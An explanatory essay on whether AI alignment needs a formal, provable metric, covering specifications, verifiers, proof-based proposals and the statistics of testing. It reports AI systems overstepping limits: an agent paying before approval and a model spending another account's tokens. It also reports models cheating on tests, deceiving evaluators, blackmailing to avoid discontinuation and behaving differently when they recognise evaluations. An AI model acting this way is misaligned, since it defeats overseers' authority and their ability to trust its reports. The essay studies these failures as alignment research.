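# Whether AI alignment needs a formal, provable metric, and what such a metric would have to satisfy

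## The question and the terms it uses

An AI system is aligned if it does what the people it serves intend or value. "AI alignment" is also the name of the research field that tries to build such systems. The field has no agreed way to tell whether a given system is aligned. Some researchers think an advanced system will not deserve trust until someone has defined good behaviour for it mathematically and proved that it meets the definition. Others think testing, a well-argued safety case or ongoing correction is enough, and some think no such proof can exist.

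Aligning an AI with what people intend is different from aligning it with what they value. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A finance director who types "pay all open invoices" has given an instruction, but if one of the invoices is forged, she presumably doesn't intend for it to be paid.

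### Why a learned system differs from a written program

An ordinary program behaves as it does because somebody wrote the behaviour down. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, gives a rule for transferring an amount *f*. If the sending account holds at least *f*, the program subtracts *f* from it and adds *f* to the receiving account. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Anyone who doubts the resulting code can find and read the lines that do the subtraction.

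Nobody can do that with a large language model. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion of them. Training starts from more or less arbitrary numbers. The network produces an output, a procedure scores it, and the numbers shift slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score. These steps repeat an enormous number of times.

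This approach is attractive because it works for things no one knows how to write down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the visual difference between cats and dogs as an example, and proposes treating a user's intentions the same way. People judge what the system does, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to do what that network predicts people will rate highly. The resulting system often behaves very well, but no one wrote the rule it follows, so the rule can't be looked up in the code.

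### An agent that pays the bills

A company might use an AI agent to handle its payments. The agent reads invoices, asks managers for approval and sends transfers from the company's account. It must never send money without authorisation.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents to work in a simulated bank, describes a run in which an agent sent a payment before the amount was approved. A manager had approved a transfer of $43,650 at 09:25. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence that supported $51,800 and asked for approval of the larger sum at 09:35. It checked at 09:37, saw that the request was still pending, and sent the $51,800 at 09:38 anyway. The manager approved that amount at 09:42. The run scored zero. In another run, the agent got approval before it paid and received full marks.

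The case is useful because apparently no one was worse off. The evidence supported the amount, and the manager agreed three minutes later. Großmann argues that outcomes alone cannot show whether a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can get lucky. The standard therefore has to exist before the event. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports a similar case outside a benchmark in June 2026, in which a research model short of test tokens spent some from another account. The model reasoned that the tokens were worthless and as good as abandoned, which may have been true, but the account holder had not given permission.

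Nobody wrote the payments agent's rule. The agent learned it from examples, and more than one rule can fit the same examples. Suppose every well-supported request in training was approved at once. Then "pay what the manager has approved" and "pay what the evidence supports" would fit every example equally well, and the agent could have learned either. The two rules would first lead to different actions when a well-supported request had to wait for the manager's approval.

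### Specification, metric, guarantee, proof

A *specification* is an exact statement of the behaviour required of a system. "Never sends unauthorised money" sounds exact already, until one tries to write it out. A first attempt might be that every transfer has an approval on record. An auditor who applies that rule to the log at the end of the day will pass the $51,800 transfer, because by then the approval is there. So the approval has to come first. It also has to cover the amount, name the payee and come from someone with authority over the account, and a single approval must not license ten transfers. A better version runs: each transfer *x* has an approval *m(x)*, issued by someone with authority over the account, that no other transfer uses, with

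payee(*x*) = payee(*m(x)*), amount(*x*) ≤ limit(*m(x)*), time(*m(x)*) < time(*x*).

Engineers who build payment systems for agents have to do this work in practice. Authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery may happen at different times and be handled by different parties, so one protocol encodes delegated authority in signed mandates. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined several such protocols. It reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and reported 40 formal-consistency findings that nobody had documented before.

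Specifications that involve time often use temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives one based on American anti-money-laundering rules:

□(amount > 10000 ⟹ ◇ file_ctr)

The formula means that whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a currency transaction report. This is exact, but an exact specification can still be the wrong one. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that has put off the report for nine years has not yet violated the formula.

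A *metric* is a rule that gives a system a score, or a pass or fail, for how well it meets a specification. (Mathematicians use the word differently, for a distance function.) The rule that gave the $51,800 run a zero is a metric of the simplest kind. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a graded one, the probability that a judge, human or software, passes an answer drawn at random from the model. The estimate is the number of passes among *N* sampled answers, divided by *N*. If 9,990 of 10,000 sampled transfers pass, the payments agent scores 0.999. The definition is mathematical, but the number is still an estimate from a sample, and the judge's mistakes affect it.

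A *guarantee* is a justified claim that a system meets a specification, either always or with at least a stated probability, under stated assumptions. "With probability at least 0.99 the agent will make no unauthorised transfer this year, provided that nobody steals a manager's password" has this form. The strength of a guarantee depends on whether its probability applies to each transfer or to the whole year. If the agent makes 10,000 independent transfers in a year, a probability of 0.9999 per transfer is weaker than 0.99 per year, because it leaves a chance of about 63% that at least one transfer goes wrong.

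A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, which a machine can check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works through a small case, an agent that may pay merchants up to a budget *B*, fees included. A gatekeeper called the Airlock enters a spending limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider to issue each payment, and the contract keeps the total of those limits within *B*. The provider lets the charges under each payment reach at most its limit and accepts no charge without a payment instruction. It follows that

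total charged ≤ sum of the limits ≤ *B*

whatever the agent tries. The argument uses no fact about what the agent's network has learned.

The proof does rely on an assumption about the provider. That assumption is a very small *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. If the provider lets a hotel add the minibar to the bill after the limit is reached, the company overspends even though every step of the proof is valid. A company usually cares about what happens after the system produces an output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

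### Verifiers, sound and complete

A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a system and decides whether to certify that it meets a specification. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that fails the specification, and *complete* if it certifies every system that meets it. The verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) check whether small changes to an input can alter a neural network's answer, and they can return true, false or unknown.

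Soundness alone is easy to get by rejecting every payments agent, and completeness alone by approving every one. Useful verifiers for networks often keep soundness and give up some completeness. *FAME* (2026) describes how this happens in one common method, which computes an outer bound on the network's possible outputs. If everything within the bound satisfies the property, so does the network. If the bound is too loose to show this, the method returns "don't know", even though the property may well hold. An incomplete verifier would lead the company to reject some good agents, while an unsound one could lead it to certify an agent that sends money to strangers.

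### Two sentences to formalise

Defining "never sends unauthorised money" took some effort, but it was possible. "Serves the company well" is harder to define. For example, the agent might consider paying a struggling supplier early, losing some interest, because the company will need that supplier next year. Deciding whether it should requires a view of the supplier's finances and next year's orders, as well as knowing who speaks for the company when the directors disagree. Logs and approvals settle whether a transfer was authorised, but nothing comparable settles whether paying early serves the company well.

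Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to write a specification from level 0, which is no specification at all, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the payments rule, are at level 3. Level 4 specifications are logical rules that contain learned components, so a rule could forbid paying a "suspicious invoice" and use a neural network to classify invoices as suspicious. "Serves the company well" is much closer to level 7.

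Another difference is that an agent can satisfy the payments rule completely, after which it gains nothing by optimising further, whereas it can always serve a company better. Dalrymple and colleagues want any safety specification to be completely satisfiable, because this reduces the pressure on a strong optimiser to keep going. However, an agent that never pays anybody also satisfies the payments rule completely, and the company that owns it would soon lose its electricity because the bills were unpaid.

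### Four claims that travel together

"Alignment needs a provable metric" packs several claims into one sentence:

1. People must be able to measure alignment.
2. The measure must be formal, a mathematical definition that leaves nothing to interpretation.
3. Someone must prove that the system has the formal property.
4. The proof must hold for good, through retraining, upgrades and greater capability.

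Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) comes close to the position that alignment needs a metric but not a formal, provable one. Its preferred metric is automated auditing, which involves no theorem. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this method very imperfect but also the best alignment metric to date.

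Formality without proof is also common. The pass rate in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* is defined exactly but only estimated in practice. Similarly, one can write the payments rule in logic and then test it by running the agent ten thousand times to see whether it breaks the rule. A proof may also stop applying, because it covers the weights of the agent's network at the time of the proof, and retraining changes them. In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed formal verification among the ways to build trust in an agent, but held that complete trust is neither possible nor necessary. They asked only for confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

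*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) disputes even the demand for measurement. It argues that a standard metric would require someone to formalise the true objective, which is rarely possible. It also argues that if people could reliably measure the gap between the true objective and its stand-in, they could already have built a better stand-in. It allows that simple, well-specified tasks may be exceptions. A person could therefore consistently demand a proof that the agent never sends unauthorised money while denying that anyone can measure whether it serves the company well.

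### Leike's two paths

Leike's *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) distinguishes two ways to ensure that all future AI systems are aligned.

On path A, alignment research stays ahead of capabilities. The most capable systems are always aligned well enough, and they never overpower people. Leike saw two ways to manage this. One is to slow capabilities research, which he expected to be prohibitively difficult. The other is to devote enough computing power to automated alignment research to find techniques that are good enough for each new generation of systems.

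Path B is a once-and-for-all solution, one that scales indefinitely, so that the remaining job is to get everyone to use it. It has four parts:

1. A formal theory of alignment, precise enough that any statement about a system comes out true or false and a theorem prover can check it. Leike attached a list of demands that such a theory would have to meet.
2. An adequate process to elicit values. Developers in 2022 mostly hired people over the internet to rank a model's answers, and Leike wanted a process that gives every human equal power over the outcome and that no technology company runs.
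3. Techniques to train systems so that they are fully aligned.
4. Formal verification tools that work on the most advanced systems.

The theory and the values together make it possible to state the theorem "this system is fully aligned" about the trained system. Verification then has to prove this theorem, which Leike expected to be enormous. He thought the hardest part was probably either the theory or the verification, and was far less sure how hard the theory would be. He wanted the process that elicits values to adapt, so "once and for all" did not mean freezing anyone's values, and he thought that locking in the values of the early 21st century would probably be catastrophic.

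Leike did not claim to know that either path A or path B is possible. He wrote that researchers would, by default, keep pushing on A until they discovered B. His January 2026 essay still follows path A, with the goal of a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people can trust with the job. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that more capable models also measure as more aligned, but that the improvement does not keep up with the higher stakes.

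Path A needs some measure of alignment, because someone has to judge whether the current generation is aligned well enough before the next one arrives, but the measure can be as informal as an audit. Path B includes all four claims. A position between the two is also possible. For example, a company could require a new proof about its payments agent after every retraining without expecting a solution that scales indefinitely.

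## The argument that advanced AI needs a provable guarantee

A once-and-for-all solution of the kind Leike sketched would take an enormous amount of work, so anyone who demands one needs a reason why auditing each new system isn't enough. Researchers have offered versions of that reason for about twenty years. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. A very capable system could fail in ways that nobody can undo.
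2. Observed good behaviour cannot give the confidence that such stakes demand.
3. Small chances of failure add up over long operation and many successor systems.
4. Only proof reaches the cases that nobody has observed.
5. People can prove a property only if they have stated it formally.

The conclusion is that advanced AI needs a formal criterion of good behaviour, and a proof that the system meets it.

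The argument is about systems whose mistakes might leave nobody able to fix anything. It doesn't apply to the payments agent. If that agent sends $51,800 to the wrong account, the company loses that money and perhaps some legal fees, and then it fixes the agent.

### What the proponents want to prove

Yudkowsky (2008) made an early version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) asks how anyone could predict what an AI will do. No general method can tell even whether an arbitrary program multiplies two numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that holds 30 tons, and she can leave a safety margin. She doesn't have to predict whether an arbitrary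 structure would hold that weight.

Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky returns to the example of chips. When a chip has 155 million transistors and can't be patched after sale, engineers prove the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine checking it. A person checking ten billion steps would miss an error somewhere, but a machine-checked proof of that length is as reliable as one of ten steps. He suggests that an AI might use the same method when it rewrites its own code, and that this might make it possible to know that its goals would remain stable through a great many rewrites.

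Yudkowsky wanted to prove that a system's goals stay the same from one version to the next. Such a proof would not show that the goals were good to begin with. His earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* warns that a designer might have a theory that preserves an invariant through self-improvement with near certainty, and still pick an invariant that doesn't do what the designer thinks it does.

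Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the person most associated with the phrase "provably beneficial" AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from what people do. Russell hopes for a theorem showing that, under stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, its behaviour will very probably be almost as valuable to people as the best that any machine of equal capacity could manage. This is much closer to a guarantee that an AI "serves the company well" than to a guarantee that it "never sends unauthorised money". The mathematics is at an early stage. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models a machine learning what a person wants, as probably the closest existing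 work to a formal theory of alignment. Leike thought it failed most of his requirements for such a theory.

A third version concerns the software and hardware that people run. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its plan on proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. People would write the specification with help from AI, and the AI would write the program and the proof. Hardware around the world would run powerful programs only if they came with a valid proof. The AI that wrote the proof wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because a bad proof would fail the check, and checking is easy enough that one existing checker is 300 lines of Python.

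Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in question will generally not be neural networks, whose insides they consider too messy to verify. By contrast, Leike's path B needs a theorem about the trained network itself. Leike estimated that for a model the size of GPT-3, the theorem alone would take up at least 175 gigabytes, and that the model has around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach avoids that theorem but requires extracting what the network has learned and expressing it as ordinary code.

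In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still proposes this and calls the technique "vericoding". In his group's tests, AI systems given only a specification produced a verified program 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three programming languages with tools for verification. On the easier task of verifying existing code, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. That is fast progress, but somebody had already worked out what the programs in these tests should do, so the results don't show that anyone can extract a language model's judgement as readable code. Tegmark conjectures that networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge as they get more intelligent. The drawback, according to the 2023 paper, is that a network might need to be at least as capable as a person before it could write down everything it knows, and by then it may be too late. The fallback is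 to have other AI systems analyse the network and recover its algorithms.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy aims for a general mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. An important part of this theory is a regret bound, which limits how much value a learner loses compared with the best available policy. The bound applies to every environment in a stated class, including environments nobody has tried. Kosoy would also accept unproven conjectures about AI if they had as much evidence behind them as the ones cryptographers rely on, which she thinks would be a big improvement on what exists.

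Orthogonal, a research organisation founded by Tamsin Leake, works on formal-goal alignment. This means writing a goal entirely in mathematics, such that pursuing it would lead to a good world, and building an AI that pursues it. The goal has to be mathematical because a goal made of human concepts depends on how the AI interprets them, and its concepts may break down and re-form as it learns. A formal goal makes it possible to state a theorem about the system, though someone would still have to show that pursuing the goal would lead to a good world.

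A system that met the requirements of one of these five proposals would not necessarily meet those of the others. For example, it could preserve its goals through every rewrite, as Yudkowsky wanted, even if Russell would find those goals appalling.

### Premise 1: failures that nobody can undo

Boilers used to explode fairly often. Engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones, and did much of this before anyone had a satisfactory theory of steam. If the early failures of advanced AI are also survivable, the same method could work, and a proof would be useful but not necessary.

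Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, has the best evidence that alignment problems can be fixed as they appear. Early in 2025, models from several companies were cheating on coding tests and deceiving evaluators, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, which he says did not age well. The company added some training data aimed at this behaviour, and the measured rate of it was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge through small improvements, so that safeguards can develop alongside it.

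The reply is that these failures were recoverable because the models were weak. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in capability were likely. The first system past some threshold might then determine what happens afterwards, and someone would have to get it right on the first try. He did not claim to be sure about the jumps, but argued that preparing for one does no harm if it never comes, whereas a plan that relies on slow growth fails catastrophically if it does. This seems to overlook that preparing by proving theorems could take decades and occupy most of the available researchers. But Leike also qualifies his confidence, writing that AI has begun to automate AI research, that progress might become much faster, and that alignment today is on "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

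Premise 1 is hard to deny as stated, since it is only the claim that a permanent failure could happen. The disagreement is about whether survivable failures will come first and be similar enough to the permanent ones for anyone to learn from them.

There is also a less obvious problem, which is that permanent failures are bad for proofs too. Kosoy calls an irreversible transition a trap and gives an example with two possible worlds. Suppose an agent has to choose action A or action B on its first day. In world 1, A leads forever to a state worth 1 a day and B leads forever to a state worth 0. In world 2 it is the other way round. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* days is

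(1 − *p*)*T* in world 1 and *pT* in world 2.

One of these is always at least *T*/2. The agent can't do better by learning, because by the time it has learned anything it is stuck. So no useful regret bound can cover both worlds. The usual theorems avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, but Kosoy says this is false of the real world, where people can walk off cliffs. Traps make a guarantee so desirable, but they also rule out one of the best-understood kinds. Any replacement has to assume that the agent knows something about the traps in advance or can ask somebody who does.

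### Premise 2: good behaviour as evidence

People trust pilots and surgeons because of their records, and a long record of good behaviour is evidence about an AI system too. But a clean record is weak evidence about failures too rare to have shown up in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also points out that a useful system has to model its surroundings, including its programmers. If passing a safety inspection would help a capable AI reach its goals, it may choose actions that make it look safer than it is. Tegmark and Omohundro add that evidence is easy to manufacture in an adversarial setting. They consider passing evaluations necessary for safety but never sufficient.

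Leike reports early signs that models notice when they are being evaluated, so this concern is no longer purely hypothetical. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic identified and removed a dataset that caused a lot of this awareness. The resulting model was much less aware of evaluations and much less misaligned, the opposite of what one would expect if awareness had been hiding bad behaviour. Leike's best guess is that the effect of awareness is real but small next to the overall improvement. That is a fair reading, but it covers only one company's models and depends on methods that look inside the network and on people being able to make sense of what they find.

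Leike more or less accepts the premise for systems well beyond human ability. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview, Filan asked what he wanted an automated alignment researcher to solve. Leike answered that aligning superintelligence would require much higher confidence than "a bunch of empirical evaluations" gives, and that formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees would be exciting. He didn't know whether either was feasible. In 2026 he described alignment beyond human understanding as improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. He disagrees with advocates of a provable guarantee about what to build next. He would build the automated researcher first, and he thinks people can check its work because it is in their own field.

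How much confidence the stakes demand is a separate question. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. This is a forecast and not a proposed standard. Still, nobody would approve a bridge with a 7% chance of collapse, and misaligned AI could endanger everyone.

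### Premise 3: risks that accumulate

Even a tiny chance of error adds up over many steps. In Yudkowsky's ten-billion-step proof, a one in a billion chance of error at each step would lead to about ten errors on average. An AI that keeps rewriting itself faces a similar problem, and *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the errors could also grow, because even small differences in how AIs choose to change themselves could lead them to pursue very different things.

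However, if each generation of systems is better at alignment research than the one before, the chance of failure at each step might shrink quickly enough that the total risk stays small, no matter how many generations follow. Leike's plan depends on something like this. A trusted AI researcher, roughly at human level, works out how to align its successor, which then does the same for the next system.

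A reader's comment under Leike's essay gives a good reason to doubt that the risk would shrink so smoothly. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research, the same mistakes will tend to appear everywhere, and there may be nobody to catch them. These would often be small errors of judgement at every stage of the work, about things such as what to plot or which results are odd enough to mention, and they would be hard to find and remove afterwards.

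The premise therefore holds if the risk at each step stays constant, but may fail if the risk falls with each step. Nobody has seen enough generations of capable models to know which happens. A proof about each step would settle the question, which is why Yudkowsky found the chip designers' method so attractive.

### Premise 4: only proof reaches unobserved cases

Tegmark and Omohundro try to show that anything short of proof is dangerous. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which every statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states. So, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

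This is right in principle for a computer considered on its own. One could list every state the machine can reach, and if none is unsafe, the list is a proof. In practice, a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it this way.

The step fails when the property concerns the world outside the computer, because the lack of a proof may then only mean that the axioms leave something out. For example, the budget proof for the payments agent assumed that the payment provider never charges more than the limit. Without that assumption, nobody can prove that the company stays within its budget. But the provider may still never exceed the limit, in which case there is no hole for an AI to exploit.

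The same example shows the main weakness of the premise. A proof covers unobserved cases only if its assumptions are true in those cases, which is an empirical question. Kosoy accepts this, and compares it to a provably secure protocol that doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She argues that a proof still helps because it replaces a series of rough arguments, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption, with a list of explicit assumptions that people can check, using physics or cognitive science where needed. Researchers can also weaken the assumptions. One paper listed on Kosoy's author page derives regret bounds for models that give a set of probability distributions for each decision, so the agent doesn't need an exactly correct description of its surroundings.

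"Only" is also too strong. Yudkowsky's civil engineer uses a theory of materials and a generous safety margin, without a machine-checked proof, to make claims about loads the bridge has never carried. Kosoy herself says that theory combined with experiment can be extremely powerful for extrapolating to new cases, even when the theory can't produce the numbers by itself. A more defensible premise would be that only an understanding of why a system behaves well can support claims about cases nobody has observed. That premise supports a great deal of theoretical research, but it leaves open whether the understanding has to take the form of a proof. A safety margin is a reasonable alternative where the danger grows gradually. Margins help much less against an intelligent adversary searching for the one weak point, and there Tegmark and Omohundro's case is much stronger.

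### Premise 5: stating the property formally

A proof requires a formal statement of what is being proved, but this doesn't mean anyone has to formalise alignment as a whole. Partial rules can already block some of the worst outcomes, and Tegmark and Omohundro plan to begin with them. They leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. Proving that a computer meets this rule would help keep thieves from stealing powerful AI systems, even if people disagree about human values.

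Their more ambitious examples are less convincing. They propose DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety, and AI systems for biochemical design that would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Defining "safe" for these proofs requires a formal account of which molecules harm people. Biologists don't have one, so the hard part of the problem remains unsolved.

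Orthogonal would rather formalise the entire goal. Critics reply that human morality relies on recognising things that don't compress into a formula. One gives the example of a robot that has to rescue someone from a burning house, and says no equation exists for that task. Another says he wouldn't trust himself to stay good by blindly obeying a formula, so he has no reason to expect it to work for an AI. In 2022, Leike considered the compromise of verifying a system against values that a second neural network has learned. But the second network would have faults of its own, and he asked how such a proof would solve the problem or even make progress on it.

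### The empiricist objection

Many researchers reject the conclusion without going through the premises, because of how deep learning developed. Engineers found its important ingredients largely by trial and error, and theory mostly came later or is still missing. These researchers would find it odd if alignment were the one part of the field where theorems came first. In a written dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo was unsure how hard alignment would be, but thought the last decade's evidence on some of the most important variables pointed towards an easier problem.

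Kosoy agrees about the history. In an interview with Will Petillo, she lists techniques that came mostly from trial and error and says there is still no good theory of why they work so well. Petillo then puts the empiricist case to her: collect data on the systems people use, find patterns, and update the theory when it turns out wrong. She answers that fixing problems as they show up "works until it doesn't work", because trends break. Behaviour may change suddenly, with no hint in the earlier data, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave quite differently. She argues that people who look only one step ahead won't see such changes coming.

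This reply is good, but the history also partly supports the empiricists. Trial and error has been very effective at finding systems that score well on a measure everyone trusts, when a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. Whether alignment is like that depends on premises 1 and 2, so the history alone can't settle the matter. The theorists, meanwhile, have produced little so far. Kosoy writes that most of the work still lies ahead, and she told Petillo that she expects to have multiple decades before AI becomes an existential threat. MIRI, which spent years on mathematical foundations, has moved to outreach and policy because, she says, its people think there isn't time to develop the theory. Anyone who shares that view and still demands a proof is in practice asking for the development of advanced AI to wait.

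The developers are proceeding without proof. Leike does not call for it in his 2026 essay. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, relies on better oversight and training, with monitoring and access controls in case the model is still misaligned, and aims to build safety cases from these measures. People can reject the demand for proof and still think alignment is far from solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, takes the position stated in its title, but also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

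### What the premises would establish

If all five premises are granted, the second and third of the four claims in "alignment needs a provable metric" follow best: the criterion must be formal, and someone must prove that the system meets it. But they follow only for the property the argument is about, which is that the system never causes an irreversible failure. A system could have that property and still do too little work or do it badly.

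The first claim, that people must be able to measure alignment, gets correspondingly little support. A pass-or-fail test of whether a system avoids permanent disasters is a metric of a sort, but it doesn't measure how well the system serves anyone. Kosoy's reason for wanting more is that an AI that does nothing is safe but useless against a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. She wants aligned systems capable enough to defend people, so avoiding disaster is only part of their specification.

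The fourth claim, that the proof must hold permanently, doesn't follow. Premise 3 requires a guarantee that covers every successor, but a new proof for each one would meet that requirement. A single lasting proof becomes necessary only if systems start to change faster than anyone can check them.

The premises also don't imply that a proof is possible, only that advanced AI needs one. Someone who accepts them all but doubts that anyone will ever produce one should conclude that nobody ought to build the system.

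## What evidence short of proof can show

Most safety decisions rest on tests, past records and an argument that these are enough. If such evidence could give enough confidence that advanced AI is safe, the lack of a proof would matter much less. A short calculation shows how much confidence the simplest kind of evidence, a series of tests with no failures, can give.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

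Suppose the payments agent has a fixed, unknown chance *p* of making an unauthorised transfer each time it pays a bill, and each payment is independent of the rest. Testers watch *n* payments and see no unauthorised transfers. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would need luck of a kind that comes up less than 5% of the time. The borderline value is where

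(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

For 10,000 clean payments, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The company makes 10,000 payments a year, so an agent with that failure rate would make three unauthorised transfers in an average year and have only about a 5% chance of a year without one. A 99% chance of a clean year requires a failure rate of about one in a million, and showing this takes three million clean tests. The company would take 300 years to make that many payments, but a simulated bank can process them much faster, so the obstacle for this agent is mostly cost.

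Failure-free operation is harder to use as evidence in aviation. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that American guidance sets a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Setting 3/*n* equal to 10⁻⁹ gives *n* = 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, during which nobody could change the software. No manufacturer does this, so a claim to meet the target has to rest mostly on evidence other than failure-free hours.

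Two papers from 1993 looked for a way around the problem for software and found none. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers having separate teams write the same program. Suppose three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying. If they fail independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testing each version takes only 3,000 hours. But different programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail together. Showing by experiment that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would again take billions of hours.

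In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of another *s* hours without one at *t*/(*t* + *s*). That chance is one half when *s* = *t*, so ten years without a failure justify only even odds of another ten. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that it helps, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets.

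Navaie uses the one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy, not as a proposed target for alignment. Aviation has accident statistics, failures that engineers can define in advance, and systems whose behaviour stays fairly stable. Alignment lacks all of these and has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour, so a specific number would not have a clear meaning. The inputs and outputs of a general-purpose system are also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that evidence should become stricter as a possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

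### Tests that resemble real use

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests come from the conditions in which people will use the system and the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Both assumptions are easier to justify for light bulbs than for AI systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks that year, it failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

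The repair seems to have worked. OpenAI says that better results on the evaluations it built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, and it recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks. This is good evidence that developers can make tests more representative. However, the developers learned what to test from failures in use, so the method works only if those failures are survivable. A test suite built this way also gives little evidence of how a model will behave on a task ten times longer than any in the suite.

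The payments agent has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The company can estimate how often the agent fails on ordinary invoices by testing it on ten thousand from last year. But that test shows very little about how the agent would handle a fraudster who studies it and sends the one invoice most likely to fool it.

### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This casts doubt on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, though a model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

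Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied the effect of this awareness in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Across 26 evaluations comprising more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

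That otherwise excellent result is uncertain because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The evaluations couldn't show whether the true rate in ordinary use was 0.4% or noticeably higher.

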